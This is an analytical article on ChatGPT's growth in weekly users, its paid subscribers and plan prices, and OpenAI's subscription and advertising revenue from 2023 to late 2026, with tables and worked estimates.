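# ChatGPT's weekly users, paying subscribers and OpenAI's revenue

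## How ChatGPT's weekly users are counted and how their number grew

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Anyone can use a limited version for free. OpenAI earns its money from people who pay for a fuller version, from advertisers, and from businesses and software developers. It usually measures ChatGPT's audience by how many people use it each week. That number was 100 million in November 2023. It had reached 1.2 billion by 29 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

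Individuals can choose among three paid plans. The software vendor Airefs lists Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20, and Pro at $100, $200 or $500 depending on usage. The free version and Go show ads. Companies buy Business or Enterprise plans and pay for each person with access. Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own software use its API and pay by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that after a price cut in July 2026, the low-cost model GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens.

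Weekly active users are the users a company counts as having used its product at least once in a week. Paying subscribers hold a paid ChatGPT plan, and the conversion rate is their number divided by the number of weekly active users at the same date. Annualised revenue, or run rate, is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to twelve months. OpenAI (2026) stated at the end of March 2026 that it was generating $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualised. TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that its actual revenue for the whole of 2025 was $13.07 billion. Annualised and actual revenue can differ widely in a growing company. Revenue per weekly user is annualised revenue divided by weekly active users. It was roughly $27 a year in March 2026, based on more than 900 million weekly users.

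The company's income breaks down as follows:

revenue = (paying subscribers × average price) + advertising and shopping + business seats and API use

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) divides the business in much the same way, into advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings and usage-based APIs. Weekly users are not a term in the identity, but they affect subscription revenue, because subscribers equal weekly users multiplied by the conversion rate, and advertising revenue, because they see the advertisements. Enterprise and API revenue depends on them much less, because a company can buy more seats or run more text through the API without any more people opening ChatGPT at home.

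### The published counts

OpenAI does not regularly publish absolute numbers of weekly users. It gives round figures at conferences and in funding announcements, nearly always as "more than" a number, so each figure is a minimum and is dated by when it was announced.

At DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference, chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had grown from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). OpenAI's conference page (OpenAI, 2025) also gives the later figure. On 4 August 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the product was on track to reach 700 million weekly users that week, up from 500 million at the end of March and four times the level of a year before (quoted in Willison, 2025). That implies about 175 million in early August 2024, which is roughly consistent with the 200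 million that eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* reports for around then.

TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) gives the figure of 400 million for February 2025. OpenAI first cited 900 million publicly when it announced a funding round in February 2026, according to Goodwin's *OpenAI*, an article for the trade site Search Engine Land. The December 2024 figure has the weakest support, but none of the growth rates below depends on it.

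| Date | Weekly users | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | Altman, in Willison |
| August 2024 | 200 million | Press report, eWEEK |
| December 2024 | 300 million | Press reports |
| February 2025 | 400 million | Press report, TNW |
| End of March 2025 | 500 million | Turley, in Willison |
| August 2025 | 700 million | Turley, in Willison |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Conference page, OpenAI |
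| February 2026 | 900 million | Funding announcement, in Goodwin |
| Mid-2026 | 1 billion | Company posts of 31 July (OpenAI) and 31 August (OpenAI) |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | Conference recap, OpenAI |

The entry for one billion relies on two statements because the July post used only the term "active users". TechSpot noted at the time that this could mean weekly or monthly users and thought weekly more likely. The August post specified more than 1 billion weekly active users of ChatGPT.

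ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, doubling about every eight months and increasing by about 30 million a month on average. Over the following year the number rose to 1.2 billion, or by about 33 million a month. Because the base was much larger, the doubling time lengthened to about 20 months.

These averages make the growth look steadier than it was. In the nine months after November 2023, ChatGPT gained about 11 million weekly users a month. Between the end of March and early October 2025, it gained close to 50 million a month. The monthly gain then fell to around 20 million and stayed there until the end of July 2026, when it rose again very sharply.

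### A billion users, seven months late

Because of this slow growth, OpenAI missed its target of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. On 28 July 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that ChatGPT was about to reach that number, citing figures shared inside the company.

The target looks more reasonable given ChatGPT's growth in mid-2025. If ChatGPT had kept adding just under 50 million users a month after October 2025, it would have passed 1 billion in February 2026. If it had kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would have reached that number in early January, almost on schedule. OpenAI was in effect betting that the percentage growth rate would hold, but even the number of users added each month fell by more than half.

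Most press accounts blame competition. TNW names Google's chatbot Gemini and a group of cheaper Chinese models. IT之家's *消息称OpenAI ChatGPT周活用户即将破10亿，但较预期晚了半年* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, names Gemini and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It also blames GPT-5, which OpenAI released in the second half of 2025, saying that users complained about the model and that growth in weekly users slowed after its launch.

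The timing gives the GPT-5 explanation only some support. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the public count still rose from 700 million to 800 million between early August and early October. If the model's reception did slow growth, the announced figures showed it only after that. OpenAI claimed in March 2026 that ChatGPT had six times the monthly web visits and mobile sessions of the next largest AI app. Rivals could still have won a good share of new users, but the press accounts do not measure how many people chose another chatbot. The people easiest to reach may also have already signed up.

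### The jump in the third quarter of 2026

It is harder to explain why the slow stretch ended than why it began. ChatGPT had nearly 1 billion weekly users on 28 July, and OpenAI announced 1.2 billion on 29 September. That is a gain of about 200 million in two months, five times the monthly pace of the first half of the year. The closest precedent in the series, the rise from 400 million to 500 million between February and the end of March 2025, added about half as many users.

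OpenAI may have changed what it was counting, as its wording shifted between posts. In July it said that "our models" had reached more than one billion active users, and CTV News reported that this covered all of the company's interfaces, including Codex, its programming tool, and ChatGPT Work, a product for multistep office tasks. In its post of 31 August, OpenAI referred to ChatGPT. A week later Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, attributed more than one billion weekly users to "our products" in *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026). The September recap refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", while 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese report on the same event, attributes the 1.2 billion to ChatGPT itself.

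The ambiguity makes only a small difference to the count. The same Chinese report puts the combined weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex at more than 35 million, about 3% of the total. Even if none of them used the ordinary chatbot, it would still have had more than 1.16 billion weekly users. Including the two products could account for at most 35 million of the 200 million users gained, and probably far fewer, because the July figure already included both. OpenAI has not said whether its total includes people who use other companies' software built on the API. They would be hard to count, since OpenAI deals with the developers, not their customers.

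If most of the gain was real growth in ChatGPT, its cause remains unknown, and the conference recap doesn't give one. OpenAI cut prices at the end of July, but only for developers and for usage credits in Codex and ChatGPT Work, so the cuts didn't affect people on the free version. Airefs lists GPT-6 Astra, the model promoted in Friar's post of 8 September, under the Pro plan, so it is unlikely to have drawn in most of the new users directly.

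OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) describes two trends that might better explain the growth, though it doesn't present them as causes. In the second quarter of 2026, usage grew fastest in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa. Messages involving images and other media also rose to 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released an image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, in April. But both trends were under way while the overall count was still growing slowly, so neither explains why it accelerated in August. The start of the academic year may have helped, because many users are young, but the same two months of 2025 brought only about 100 million new weekly users, half as many as in 2026.

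### What a weekly count does not measure

OpenAI announces round user totals without defining them, but its research pages are more exact. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts people as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, and it excludes users under 18 and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. It is not clear whether the announced totals follow the same rules. If they include minors, they cover a wider population than the research does.

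A weekly user count gives the same weight to someone who asks one question that week as to someone who works with ChatGPT all day. Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* reports more than 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in mid-2025, an average of about 26 per user, or fewer than four a day. Usage varies widely around that average. Among adults, those aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the 2.6 billion daily messages, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). The number of messages matters to OpenAI at least as much as the number of users, because the company pays for the computing behind every answer and sells advertising alongside some of them.

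OpenAI has acknowledged that its user count may include some people more than once. Someone who uses ChatGPT on several devices without logging in may be counted once for each device, and someone who has accounts under several email addresses may be counted once for each account. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much this inflates the total.

There is even less evidence on whether people keep using ChatGPT. Both Friar and the adoption study report that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day than they did at first and have tried about twice as many kinds of task. The data come from a 0.1% sample of accounts opened between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026, with activity followed to the end of May. Only accounts opened before December could have reached the six-month mark by then, so the result is based on about six weeks of sign-ups. The sample also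 excludes people who sent nothing in their first 28 days. The study shows that people who took up ChatGPT use it more over time, but it does not give the share of new users who were still using it after six months, which an estimate of future subscriptions would need.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and academic co-authors, is the fullest account of what people do with ChatGPT. The researchers used automated classifiers, with no human readers, to sort a sample of conversations by topic and purpose. OpenAI puts the sample at 1.5 million conversations. They found that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, with faster growth in lower-income countries, and that the share of messages unrelated to work had risen from 53% to more than 70%. The rise in non-work use matters for revenue because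 someone planning dinner has less reason to pay $20 a month than someone whose job depends on the answers. The data came from OpenAI's internal records, which are more detailed than anything an outsider could obtain, but the paper is therefore not an independent check on the company's totals.

The analytics firm Sensor Tower independently estimated that ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion monthly active users in May 2026, according to Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026), which warns that the firm's method differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI's weekly count at that time was between 900 million and 1 billion. If both figures described the same population, between 82% and 91% of monthly users would have used ChatGPT in any given week. That share would be very high for a mostly free product, so the two methods probably cover different sets of users or treat duplicates differently.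 The comparison still supports the order of magnitude of OpenAI's claim. It doesn't show how many people keep using ChatGPT, and Yellow's *ChatGPT Hits One Billion Monthly App Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI released no retention figures alongside the estimate.

The count of ChatGPT's users depends heavily on the unit chosen. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), a study of household web traffic, identified 9,481 households that visited ChatGPT's website over ten months, though its coverage varied with the type of activity record it used. The study treated a household's visits to one conversation as a single session unless more than an hour passed between them. Changing that limit to thirty minutes or five hours made little difference to the main result, the share of use that led to visits to other websites. OpenAI counts accounts and devices rather than households, so its figures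 will treat a family sharing one computer quite differently.

Business customers are largely missing from the detailed evidence. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts and excludes enterprise plans and Codex. OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

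## How many users pay, and how much

OpenAI announces subscriber totals even less often than weekly user totals, and it has changed what the subscriber totals include. Some cover only individuals on paid plans, while others also count the seats that companies and universities buy.

The oldest total still in circulation, from September 2024, is 11 million paying users, including 1 million on business plans. Two reports from that month give the figures behind it. The New York Times, in a passage that Willison quotes, cited internal documents showing that roughly 10 million people paid $20 a month. Reuters' *OpenAI hits more than 1 million paid business users* reported that OpenAI had just passed a million users on Enterprise, Team and Edu, its plans for organisations, up from 600,000 in April.

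The Information reported that ChatGPT had 15.5 million paid subscribers at the end of 2024 and, citing an OpenAI spokesperson, 20 million in spring 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information reports* (2025) gives a figure of about 35 million for July 2025, counting only Plus and Pro subscribers. Reuters could not verify the report from The Information on which that figure is based.

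A gain of 15 million subscribers in about four months is steep, but it fits OpenAI's revenue at the time. At $20 a month each, 35 million subscribers would bring in $700 million a month, or $8.4 billion a year. Annualised revenue had just reached $12 billion, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI Hits $12 Billion in Annualized Revenue*, so subscriptions would have made up about 70% of it. The previous October, Friar had put consumers' share of revenue at roughly 75%, in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says 75% of Its Revenue Comes From Paying Consumers* (2024).

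Business seats grew faster, from a smaller base. Quartz reported 3 million in June 2025, and TBPN Digest's *Sarah Friar* (2025), a summary of an interview with Friar, gives 5 million for August. *OpenAI Hits 1 Million Business Customers* (Shein, 2025) reports more than 7 million by November.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, reports more than 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. At a press briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. According to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026), that total includes both individuals and businesses, and OpenAI has not disclosed the split.

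The conversion rate at each date, using the nearest weekly count, was:

| Date | Payers | Who is included | Weekly users | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 11 million | Consumers and businesses | 200 million | 5.5% |
| End of 2024 | 15.5 million | Not specified | 300 million | 5.2% |
| Spring 2025 | 20 million | Not specified | 500 million | 4.0% |
| July 2025 | 35 million | Plus and Pro | 700 million | 5.0% |
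| August 2025 | 40 million | Plus and Pro, with business seats | 700 million | 5.7% |
| February 2026 | 50 million | Consumers | 900 million | 5.6% |
| February 2026 | 59 million | Consumers and businesses | 900 million | 6.6% |
| December 2026 | 100 million | Consumers and businesses | 1,200 million | 8.3% |

Most of these inputs are rounded minimums, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The rate also includes subscribers who don't open ChatGPT in a given week, so it is not strictly a share of weekly users.

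### Where the figure of 5% comes from

The figure goes back at least to Friar's interview of 28 October 2024. Bloomberg reported that ChatGPT had 250 million weekly users and that OpenAI was converting free users to the paid product at a rate of 5% to 6%. If Friar meant the share of weekly users who were paying, ChatGPT had between 12.5 million and 15 million subscribers. That is plausible, since it had 11 million in September, or 4.4% of 250 million, and 15.5 million by the end of the year. Friar may instead have meant that 5% to 6% of free users eventually upgrade, a rate that could differ a good deal from the share paying at any one time.

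The Decoder's *ChatGPT reaches new growth milestones and runs into capacity issues* reports that the share of weekly users who paid then fell from 5% to 4% in early 2025. Subscribers had grown by about 30% in three months, but weekly users had grown by about two-thirds. In July 2025, there were 35 million subscribers, which brought the share back to 5%. Reuters reported the July figure that November, and it became widely used even though it was becoming outdated.

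In the third quarter of 2026, about 8.5% of ChatGPT users paid, a slightly higher share than in the previous quarter. This figure comes from The Information's report on an investor call, which 孙 (2026) summarises in Chinese in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*. ChatGPT gained about 22 million payers that quarter, bringing the total to nearly 100 million, and 200 million free users.

These numbers are roughly consistent. Subtracting the quarter's additions from 100 million payers and 1.1 billion free users leaves about 78 million payers and 900 million free users at the end of June, so 8.0% of users paid. The total is close to the one The Information gave for late July. About one in ten of the users added during the quarter paid, which raised the overall rate. The reported 8.5% is a little high, since 8.5% of 1.2 billion users is 102 million rather than 100 million, but rounding could explain the gap.

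It is less clear whether the autumn figures include business subscribers. 孙 lists the payers under OpenAI's consumer business. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) does the same when reporting Friar's statement of 10 November that subscribers had passed 100 million. But OpenAI's December total, also "more than 100 million", explicitly included business plans, so the autumn figures probably did too.

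In November 2025, Reuters reported that OpenAI expected 8.5% of 2.6 billion weekly users, or about 220 million people, to be paying by 2030. ChatGPT reached roughly that percentage four years early, partly by selling a much cheaper plan, but with fewer than half as many payers.

### Why subscribers did not double between February and December 2026

The number of subscribers grew by about 69% in nine months, from 59 million in February to 100 million in December. The February total adds 9 million business users to the 50 million figure, which left them out, as Kowalski (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*. Without this adjustment, the number of subscribers would appear to have doubled.

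Consumer subscriptions could have doubled only if they made up nearly all of the December total. If business seats had stayed at 9 million, there would have been 91 million consumer subscribers, 82% more than in February. But business seats had nearly doubled in the six months before February. If they doubled again, to 18 million, there would have been 82 million consumer subscribers, an increase of 64%. Consumer subscribers would then have made up between 6.8% and 7.6% of weekly users, compared with 5.6% in February.

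The corrected increase is still large, since the number of payers grew roughly twice as fast as the number of weekly users, which rose by about a third over the same period. The announced figures are minimums, so actual growth could be somewhat higher or lower, but probably not by enough to change that conclusion.

### What the plans cost

In 2024 OpenAI expected to raise the monthly price of Plus by $2 before the end of the year and to $44 within five years, according to the documents Willison quotes. Plus still costs $20, and OpenAI has instead added cheaper and more expensive plans.

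OpenAI launched its cheap plan, Go, outside the United States first. By the time it reached American users at $8 a month, Go had launched in 171 countries since August 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. The price varies by country, and The Information gives about $5 for markets such as India. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* says subscribers get ten times as many messages, file uploads and images as free users, and a longer memory. The Plus plan adds models for work that needs more reasoning.

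OpenAI has split Pro, which used to have a single price of $200, into three versions. The $100 version is for people who program heavily with Codex, and eWeek's *OpenAI Courts ‘Vibe Coders’ With New $100 ChatGPT Plan* describes it as a response to Anthropic's $100 plan. The versions differ mainly in how much subscribers can use Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI doubled those allowances on the $100 and $500 versions on 29 October, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

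OpenAI's subscriber totals count each subscriber once, although at American list prices someone on the $500 plan pays more than sixty times as much as someone on Go.

### The forecast of 122 million subscribers

Subscriber numbers and revenue can diverge widely because plans differ in price. At the start of 2026, OpenAI forecast that it would have 122 million consumer subscribers that year, The Information reported in the spring. OpenAI expected Go to grow about 36 times, to 112 million subscribers, and Plus to shrink by 80%, to about 9 million, as tens of millions of people moved to Go, the cheaper plan. It expected Pro to double but remain below 1% of the total.

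Those changes imply starting counts of about 3 million people on Go (112 million divided by 36) and roughly 44 or 45 million on Plus (9 million is a fifth of that). The total of about 47 million is consistent with the more than 50 million consumer subscribers that OpenAI announced in late February, after what it called record months for new subscribers.

At American list prices, and leaving out Pro, the sum is as follows:

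| Plan | Subscribers at the start | Monthly revenue | Forecast subscribers | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, $8 | 3 million | $24 million | 112 million | $896 million |
| Plus, $20 | 44 million | $880 million | 9 million | $180 million |
| Total | 47 million | $904 million | 121 million | $1,076 million |

The number of subscribers grows to about 2.6 times its earlier level, while monthly revenue rises only 19%, from about $0.90 billion to $1.08 billion. The average subscriber's monthly payment falls from a little over $19 to just under $9.

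Downgrades account for the difference. If the 35 million people leaving Plus all move to Go, OpenAI loses $12 a month on each of them, or $420 million a month in total. The other 74 million new Go subscribers bring in $592 million, which leaves a gain of $172 million. OpenAI needs three new Go subscribers to make up for every two people who downgrade. A conversion rate rises with new subscribers but doesn't change when someone moves from Plus to Go, because that person is still paying.

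The forecast allows for about 1 million Pro subscribers, up from perhaps half a million. At $200 each, they would pay $200 million a month, more than the 9 million Plus subscribers combined. Including Pro raises revenue growth to about 27%, still far below the growth in subscribers.

Lower prices for Go outside the United States have the opposite effect. With Pro left out again, monthly revenue would fall below its starting level if Go subscribers paid less than about $6.40 on average. That could easily happen, since an even split between subscribers paying $8 and $5 would average only $6.50. India, one of the cheaper markets, was ChatGPT's second-largest, with around 100 million weekly users in early 2026, according to CIOL's *ChatGPT passes 900 million weekly users as paid base grows*. Free or discounted introductory offers would lower the average further wherever OpenAI counts the people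 using them as subscribers.

OpenAI was willing to accept the lower price because it hoped to more than make up the difference with advertising, which Go subscribers also see. Without ads, the plan would have added a very large number of customers but little revenue.

The 122 million was a forecast, though some websites later presented it as a count of people already paying. In December, ChatGPT had just over 100 million paying users, even counting business users.

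### What subscribers paid in practice

OpenAI has not said how many people are on each plan, but its revenue gives a rough idea of what they pay on average. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* puts revenue at $10 billion for July to September 2026. About half of that came from consumers, according to 孙, or about $1.67 billion a month. Advertising reached an annualised $1 billion by the end of August, or about $83 million a month, which leaves nearly $1.6 billion a month from subscriptions.

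The number of paying users rose from about 78 million to nearly 100 million during the quarter, averaging about 89 million. If all of them were consumers, they paid an average of about $18 a month, and if some were business users, the average consumer paid more. The forecast mix of plans, including Pro, would have produced an average of only about $10.50.

By autumn, then, far fewer subscribers had probably moved to Go than OpenAI had forecast. The estimate is rough, because "about half" is a rounded share and consumer revenue may include extra usage credits. An average also doesn't show how many people are on Go, since a few expensive subscriptions offset many cheap ones. For example, the average would be $18.50 if half of subscribers paid $8, 47.5% paid $20 and 2.5% paid $200.

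The average payment seems to be falling. In the third quarter, the number of payers grew by about 28%, while consumer revenue grew by 20%. Part of that gap is due to timing, because someone who subscribed in September paid for only one month of the quarter. The rest may be because new subscribers chose Go more often than existing ones had, or joined in countries where it costs less.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* reports that in August OpenAI also removed the limit on text chats for free users and upgraded its paid plans. Removing the limit weakened one reason to buy Go, but ChatGPT still added 22 million paying subscribers that quarter. Many of them presumably wanted something other than more text chats, such as images, file uploads, stronger models or more time with Codex. Since December, Plus and the more expensive plans have also included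 Dots, an agent that keeps working on tasks in the background, in every region where OpenAI sells those plans.

The announced totals don't show how many people cancel. Each is the number of payers left after cancellations, so the same growth could come from loyal subscribers or from rapid turnover. If 5% of the 78 million payers at the end of June had cancelled each month, OpenAI would have had to replace nearly 12 million over the quarter before the total could grow. At 2% a month, it would have had to replace fewer than 5 million. A subscription's value depends heavily on the cost of finding those replacements and on how long an $8 subscriber stays, and OpenAI's announcements cover neither.

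## Advertising and shopping as income from users who do not pay

In a talk at Harvard in May 2024, Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI's business. In January 2026, when more than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users paid nothing, OpenAI announced that it would start testing ads. Search Engine Land noted that month that Altman had also warned that ads could erode trust. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) presents advertising as a way to fund the computing behind the free version and the cheap Go plan.

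The ad test began in the United States on 9 February 2026. In March OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August it had launched ads in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. On 31 August OpenAI put the total at more than 40 countries. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports 89 countries for the same month. The higher count may include India and the countries in Europe, the Middle East and North Africa where OpenAI opened self-service ad buying later on 31 August.

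### How ChatGPT selects and sells an ad

OpenAI shows ads to logged-in adults on the free version and the Go plan, but not to subscribers to Plus, Pro or the business plans. It doesn't show ads to anyone who says they are under 18 or whom its software predicts to be a minor, and it keeps ads away from conversations about sensitive subjects such as health and politics. When the ad test began, free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

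An ad appears below ChatGPT's answer and is labeled as sponsored. It has a headline, short text, an image and a link to the advertiser's website. Someone asking for recipes, for example, might see an ad for a grocery delivery service.

Advertisers describe the conversations where their product might be relevant, instead of buying particular search words as they can on Google. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls these descriptions context hints. The system weighs the hints against the current conversation, the ad's text and the page it links to. If the user has left personalisation on, it also uses their other activity in ChatGPT.

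Eligible ads then compete in a second-price auction weighted by relevance. OpenAI hasn't published the formula, but auctions of this kind usually multiply each bid by a relevance score and pick the highest result. Suppose a shoe shop bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.4, and a running club bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. The club wins with a score of 2.4 to the shop's 2.0. It pays $2.50 a click, just enough to match the shop's score (2.0 divided by 0.8). A badly matched advertiser can still win by bidding much more.

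OpenAI at first sold ads only to a small group of companies and charged for every thousand times an ad appeared. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) describes how in May it added payment by the click and opened Ads Manager, a website where businesses of any size can set a budget and upload ads themselves. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been piloting the tool for months. Large advertising agencies such as WPP and Publicis can also buy ads for their clients. OpenAI now suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. Advertisers can have their ads aimed at people likely to buy or sign up, though they may still pay by the click.

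OpenAI promises that advertisers never see anyone's conversations and that it won't sell them users' data. Advertisers receive totals, such as the number of views and clicks. They can also send OpenAI data on what people did after clicking an ad, by putting a pixel, a small piece of tracking code, on their websites. OpenAI uses this data to measure results and to choose later ads.

OpenAI's advertising system now uses far more of what people have typed than the company first planned, though the changes do not break its promise to keep chats private from advertisers. In January OpenAI planned to choose ads based on the current conversation. By the start of the test in February, the system also used past chats and earlier reactions to ads. By the end of August, advertisers could also target custom audiences.

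### From $100 million to $3 billion

OpenAI and its executives have given advertising revenue only as a run rate:

| Date in 2026 | Annualised revenue | Equivalent per month | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | $100 million | $8 million | Press reports |
| 31 August | $1 billion | $83 million | Company post, OpenAI |
| Before the holidays | $2 billion | $167 million | Friar, in EconoTimes |
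| Early December | $3 billion | $250 million | Friar, in EconoTimes |

The last figure needs the most caution because it may reflect a single day's sales. Friar told an industry event that the business had been running at $2 billion a year and reached $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, 30 November, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year. If the $3 billion is that day's sales multiplied by 365, ChatGPT sold about $8.2 million of advertising that day, up from about $5.5 million on an ordinary day beforehand. The extra sales would raise the annual run rate by $1 billion but add less than $3 million to the year's revenue. The $2 billion is a better guide to the size of the business, at least until January's figures show how much of the increase lasted.

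OpenAI probably fell well short of its reported 2026 target of $2.5 billion. The target covers everything collected during the year, and ads brought in very little during the first half, so the December run rate doesn't show that the company met it. A rough estimate of the year's total assumes that the run rate rose steadily between the known points, with the spring figure placed at the end of March and the $2 billion in late November. On that assumption, OpenAI took in about $240 million by the end of August and another $350 million by late November. The rest of the year would add between $200 million and $300 million, depending on whether the holiday pace held, for a total of $790 million to $890 million.

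That makes $0.8 billion to $0.9 billion, which is about a third of the target and between 2% and 3% of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI has projected for 2026. The true total could be lower, because fast-growing businesses tend to grow by a percentage, so more of the increase comes near the end of each period.

In early September, before the run rate doubled, Battelle (2026) made a lower estimate of about $500 million for the first full year in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*. Even that is about three times what Google earned in the first year of AdWords, its search advertising system, and six times what Facebook earned in the first year of advertising in its news feed, after adjusting for inflation. But ChatGPT had a far larger audience when it started selling ads than either company had when it started.

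### What a non-paying user brings in

At $2 billion a year, advertising brings in roughly $1.80 for each of the about 1.1 billion weekly users who do not pay. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, as much as advertising earns from more than 130 non-paying users. At the Cyber Monday pace, advertising would bring in about $2.70 a year per non-paying user.

The division is only approximate, because Go subscribers also see ads and contribute to the revenue. But even if all 100 million paying subscribers were on Go, counting them would lower the average only to about $1.67. A larger error makes the average too low, because many non-paying users are minors, don't log in or live in countries without ads. If only half of non-paying users see ads, each of those who do brings in about $3.60.

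OpenAI had hoped that advertising would make up for the revenue it loses when people move from Plus to Go. Each person who moves pays $144 less a year at American prices. To replace that, OpenAI would have to earn about 80 times as much from the person's ads as it earns from the average non-paying user. Go subscribers can send more messages and many live in rich countries, so they are probably worth more than average to advertisers, but hardly 80 times more. For now, Go makes money for OpenAI by attracting people who would otherwise have paid nothing, while ads recover very little of the revenue lost when someone downgrades from Plus.

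The average is low partly because people rarely click on ads. If advertisers paid only for clicks, at $3 to $5 each, $2 billion would buy 400 million to 670 million clicks a year, or about one per non-paying user every two or three years. The real number of clicks is probably higher, because winners in a second-price auction usually pay less than their maximum bid.

Ad revenue of $1.80 per user could cover short text answers from a cheap model, but not much image generation or long reasoning. At the mid-2025 average of 26 messages a week, 1.1 billion people would send about 1.5 trillion messages a year, and advertising would bring in about 0.13 cents for each. At the price developers pay for GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output cost about 0.08 cents. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what a free answer costs it.

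Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns far more from each user. Its annual report for 2024 shows about $161 billion in advertising revenue and 3.35 billion people using at least one of its apps each day in December, or about $48 per daily user. A weekly count would include more people and lower the average somewhat, but ChatGPT would still be far behind. Alphabet's annual reports give Google's advertising revenue but not its total number of users, so the same calculation isn't possible for Google.

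In its long-term plans, OpenAI assumes that it can close most of this gap. Battelle notes that the company promised $100 billion in advertising revenue in its fifth year, 2030. OpenAI also expected to have 2.6 billion weekly users by then, about 2.4 billion of them not paying. It would have to earn about $42 a year from each non-paying user, close to what Meta earned per daily user in 2024.

Battelle calculates that OpenAI would miss that target by $67 billion even if its ads grew as fast as Google's did in their first five years. Its ad revenue would then be $33 billion, or about $14 per non-paying user. Battelle doubts that OpenAI can grow that fast. Google and Facebook grew while companies were moving their advertising budgets from print and television to the internet, but digital advertising already accounts for more than 70% of ad spending. OpenAI would have to take much of its revenue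 from those two companies, which have more data about advertisers and users.

### What advertisers have found

Advertisers aren't yet sure that the ads work. In late August several agencies complained on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, and MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its first billion a few days later. During the pilot, an ad buyer had told Digiday that "advertisers don't know what a ChatGPT user is worth" and that OpenAI didn't know either. Google's first advertisers could at least see how many people searched for a word before deciding what to bid.

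OpenAI's evidence of good results is two examples that it selected. Over 28 days, one online shop made $3 in sales for every $1 it spent on ads. Whether that was profitable depends on the shop's margins. A retailer that keeps 30 cents of each dollar in sales after paying for the goods would have earned back only 90 cents of each dollar it spent on ads. A technology partner reported that more than 80% of the visits it got from ChatGPT ads came from new customers.

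Spending doubled in the three months after the agencies complained, so many advertisers evidently thought the ads worth trying. But OpenAI was also expanding to new countries and admitting small businesses throughout those months, so the total could keep rising for some time even if many early advertisers gave up. By the end of August OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers, which implies that the average advertiser was spending less than $50,000 a year, a trial budget for a large brand. The share of advertisers who keep buying after their first few months would be better evidence, but OpenAI hasn't released it.

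### Whether advertising changes the answers

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* asks how people could trust ChatGPT to put accuracy before profit if OpenAI trained it to bring in advertising revenue. A chatbot could recommend a sponsor's product in the middle of an answer, and the recommendation would look the same as one that money had not influenced. The article also doubts that software can reliably recognise sensitive subjects among billions of personal questions.

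OpenAI replies that ads do not influence answers. It also says that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. Putting ads in a separate box below the answer makes it easier to keep them from influencing answers, because the company can sell the space without changing the text above it.

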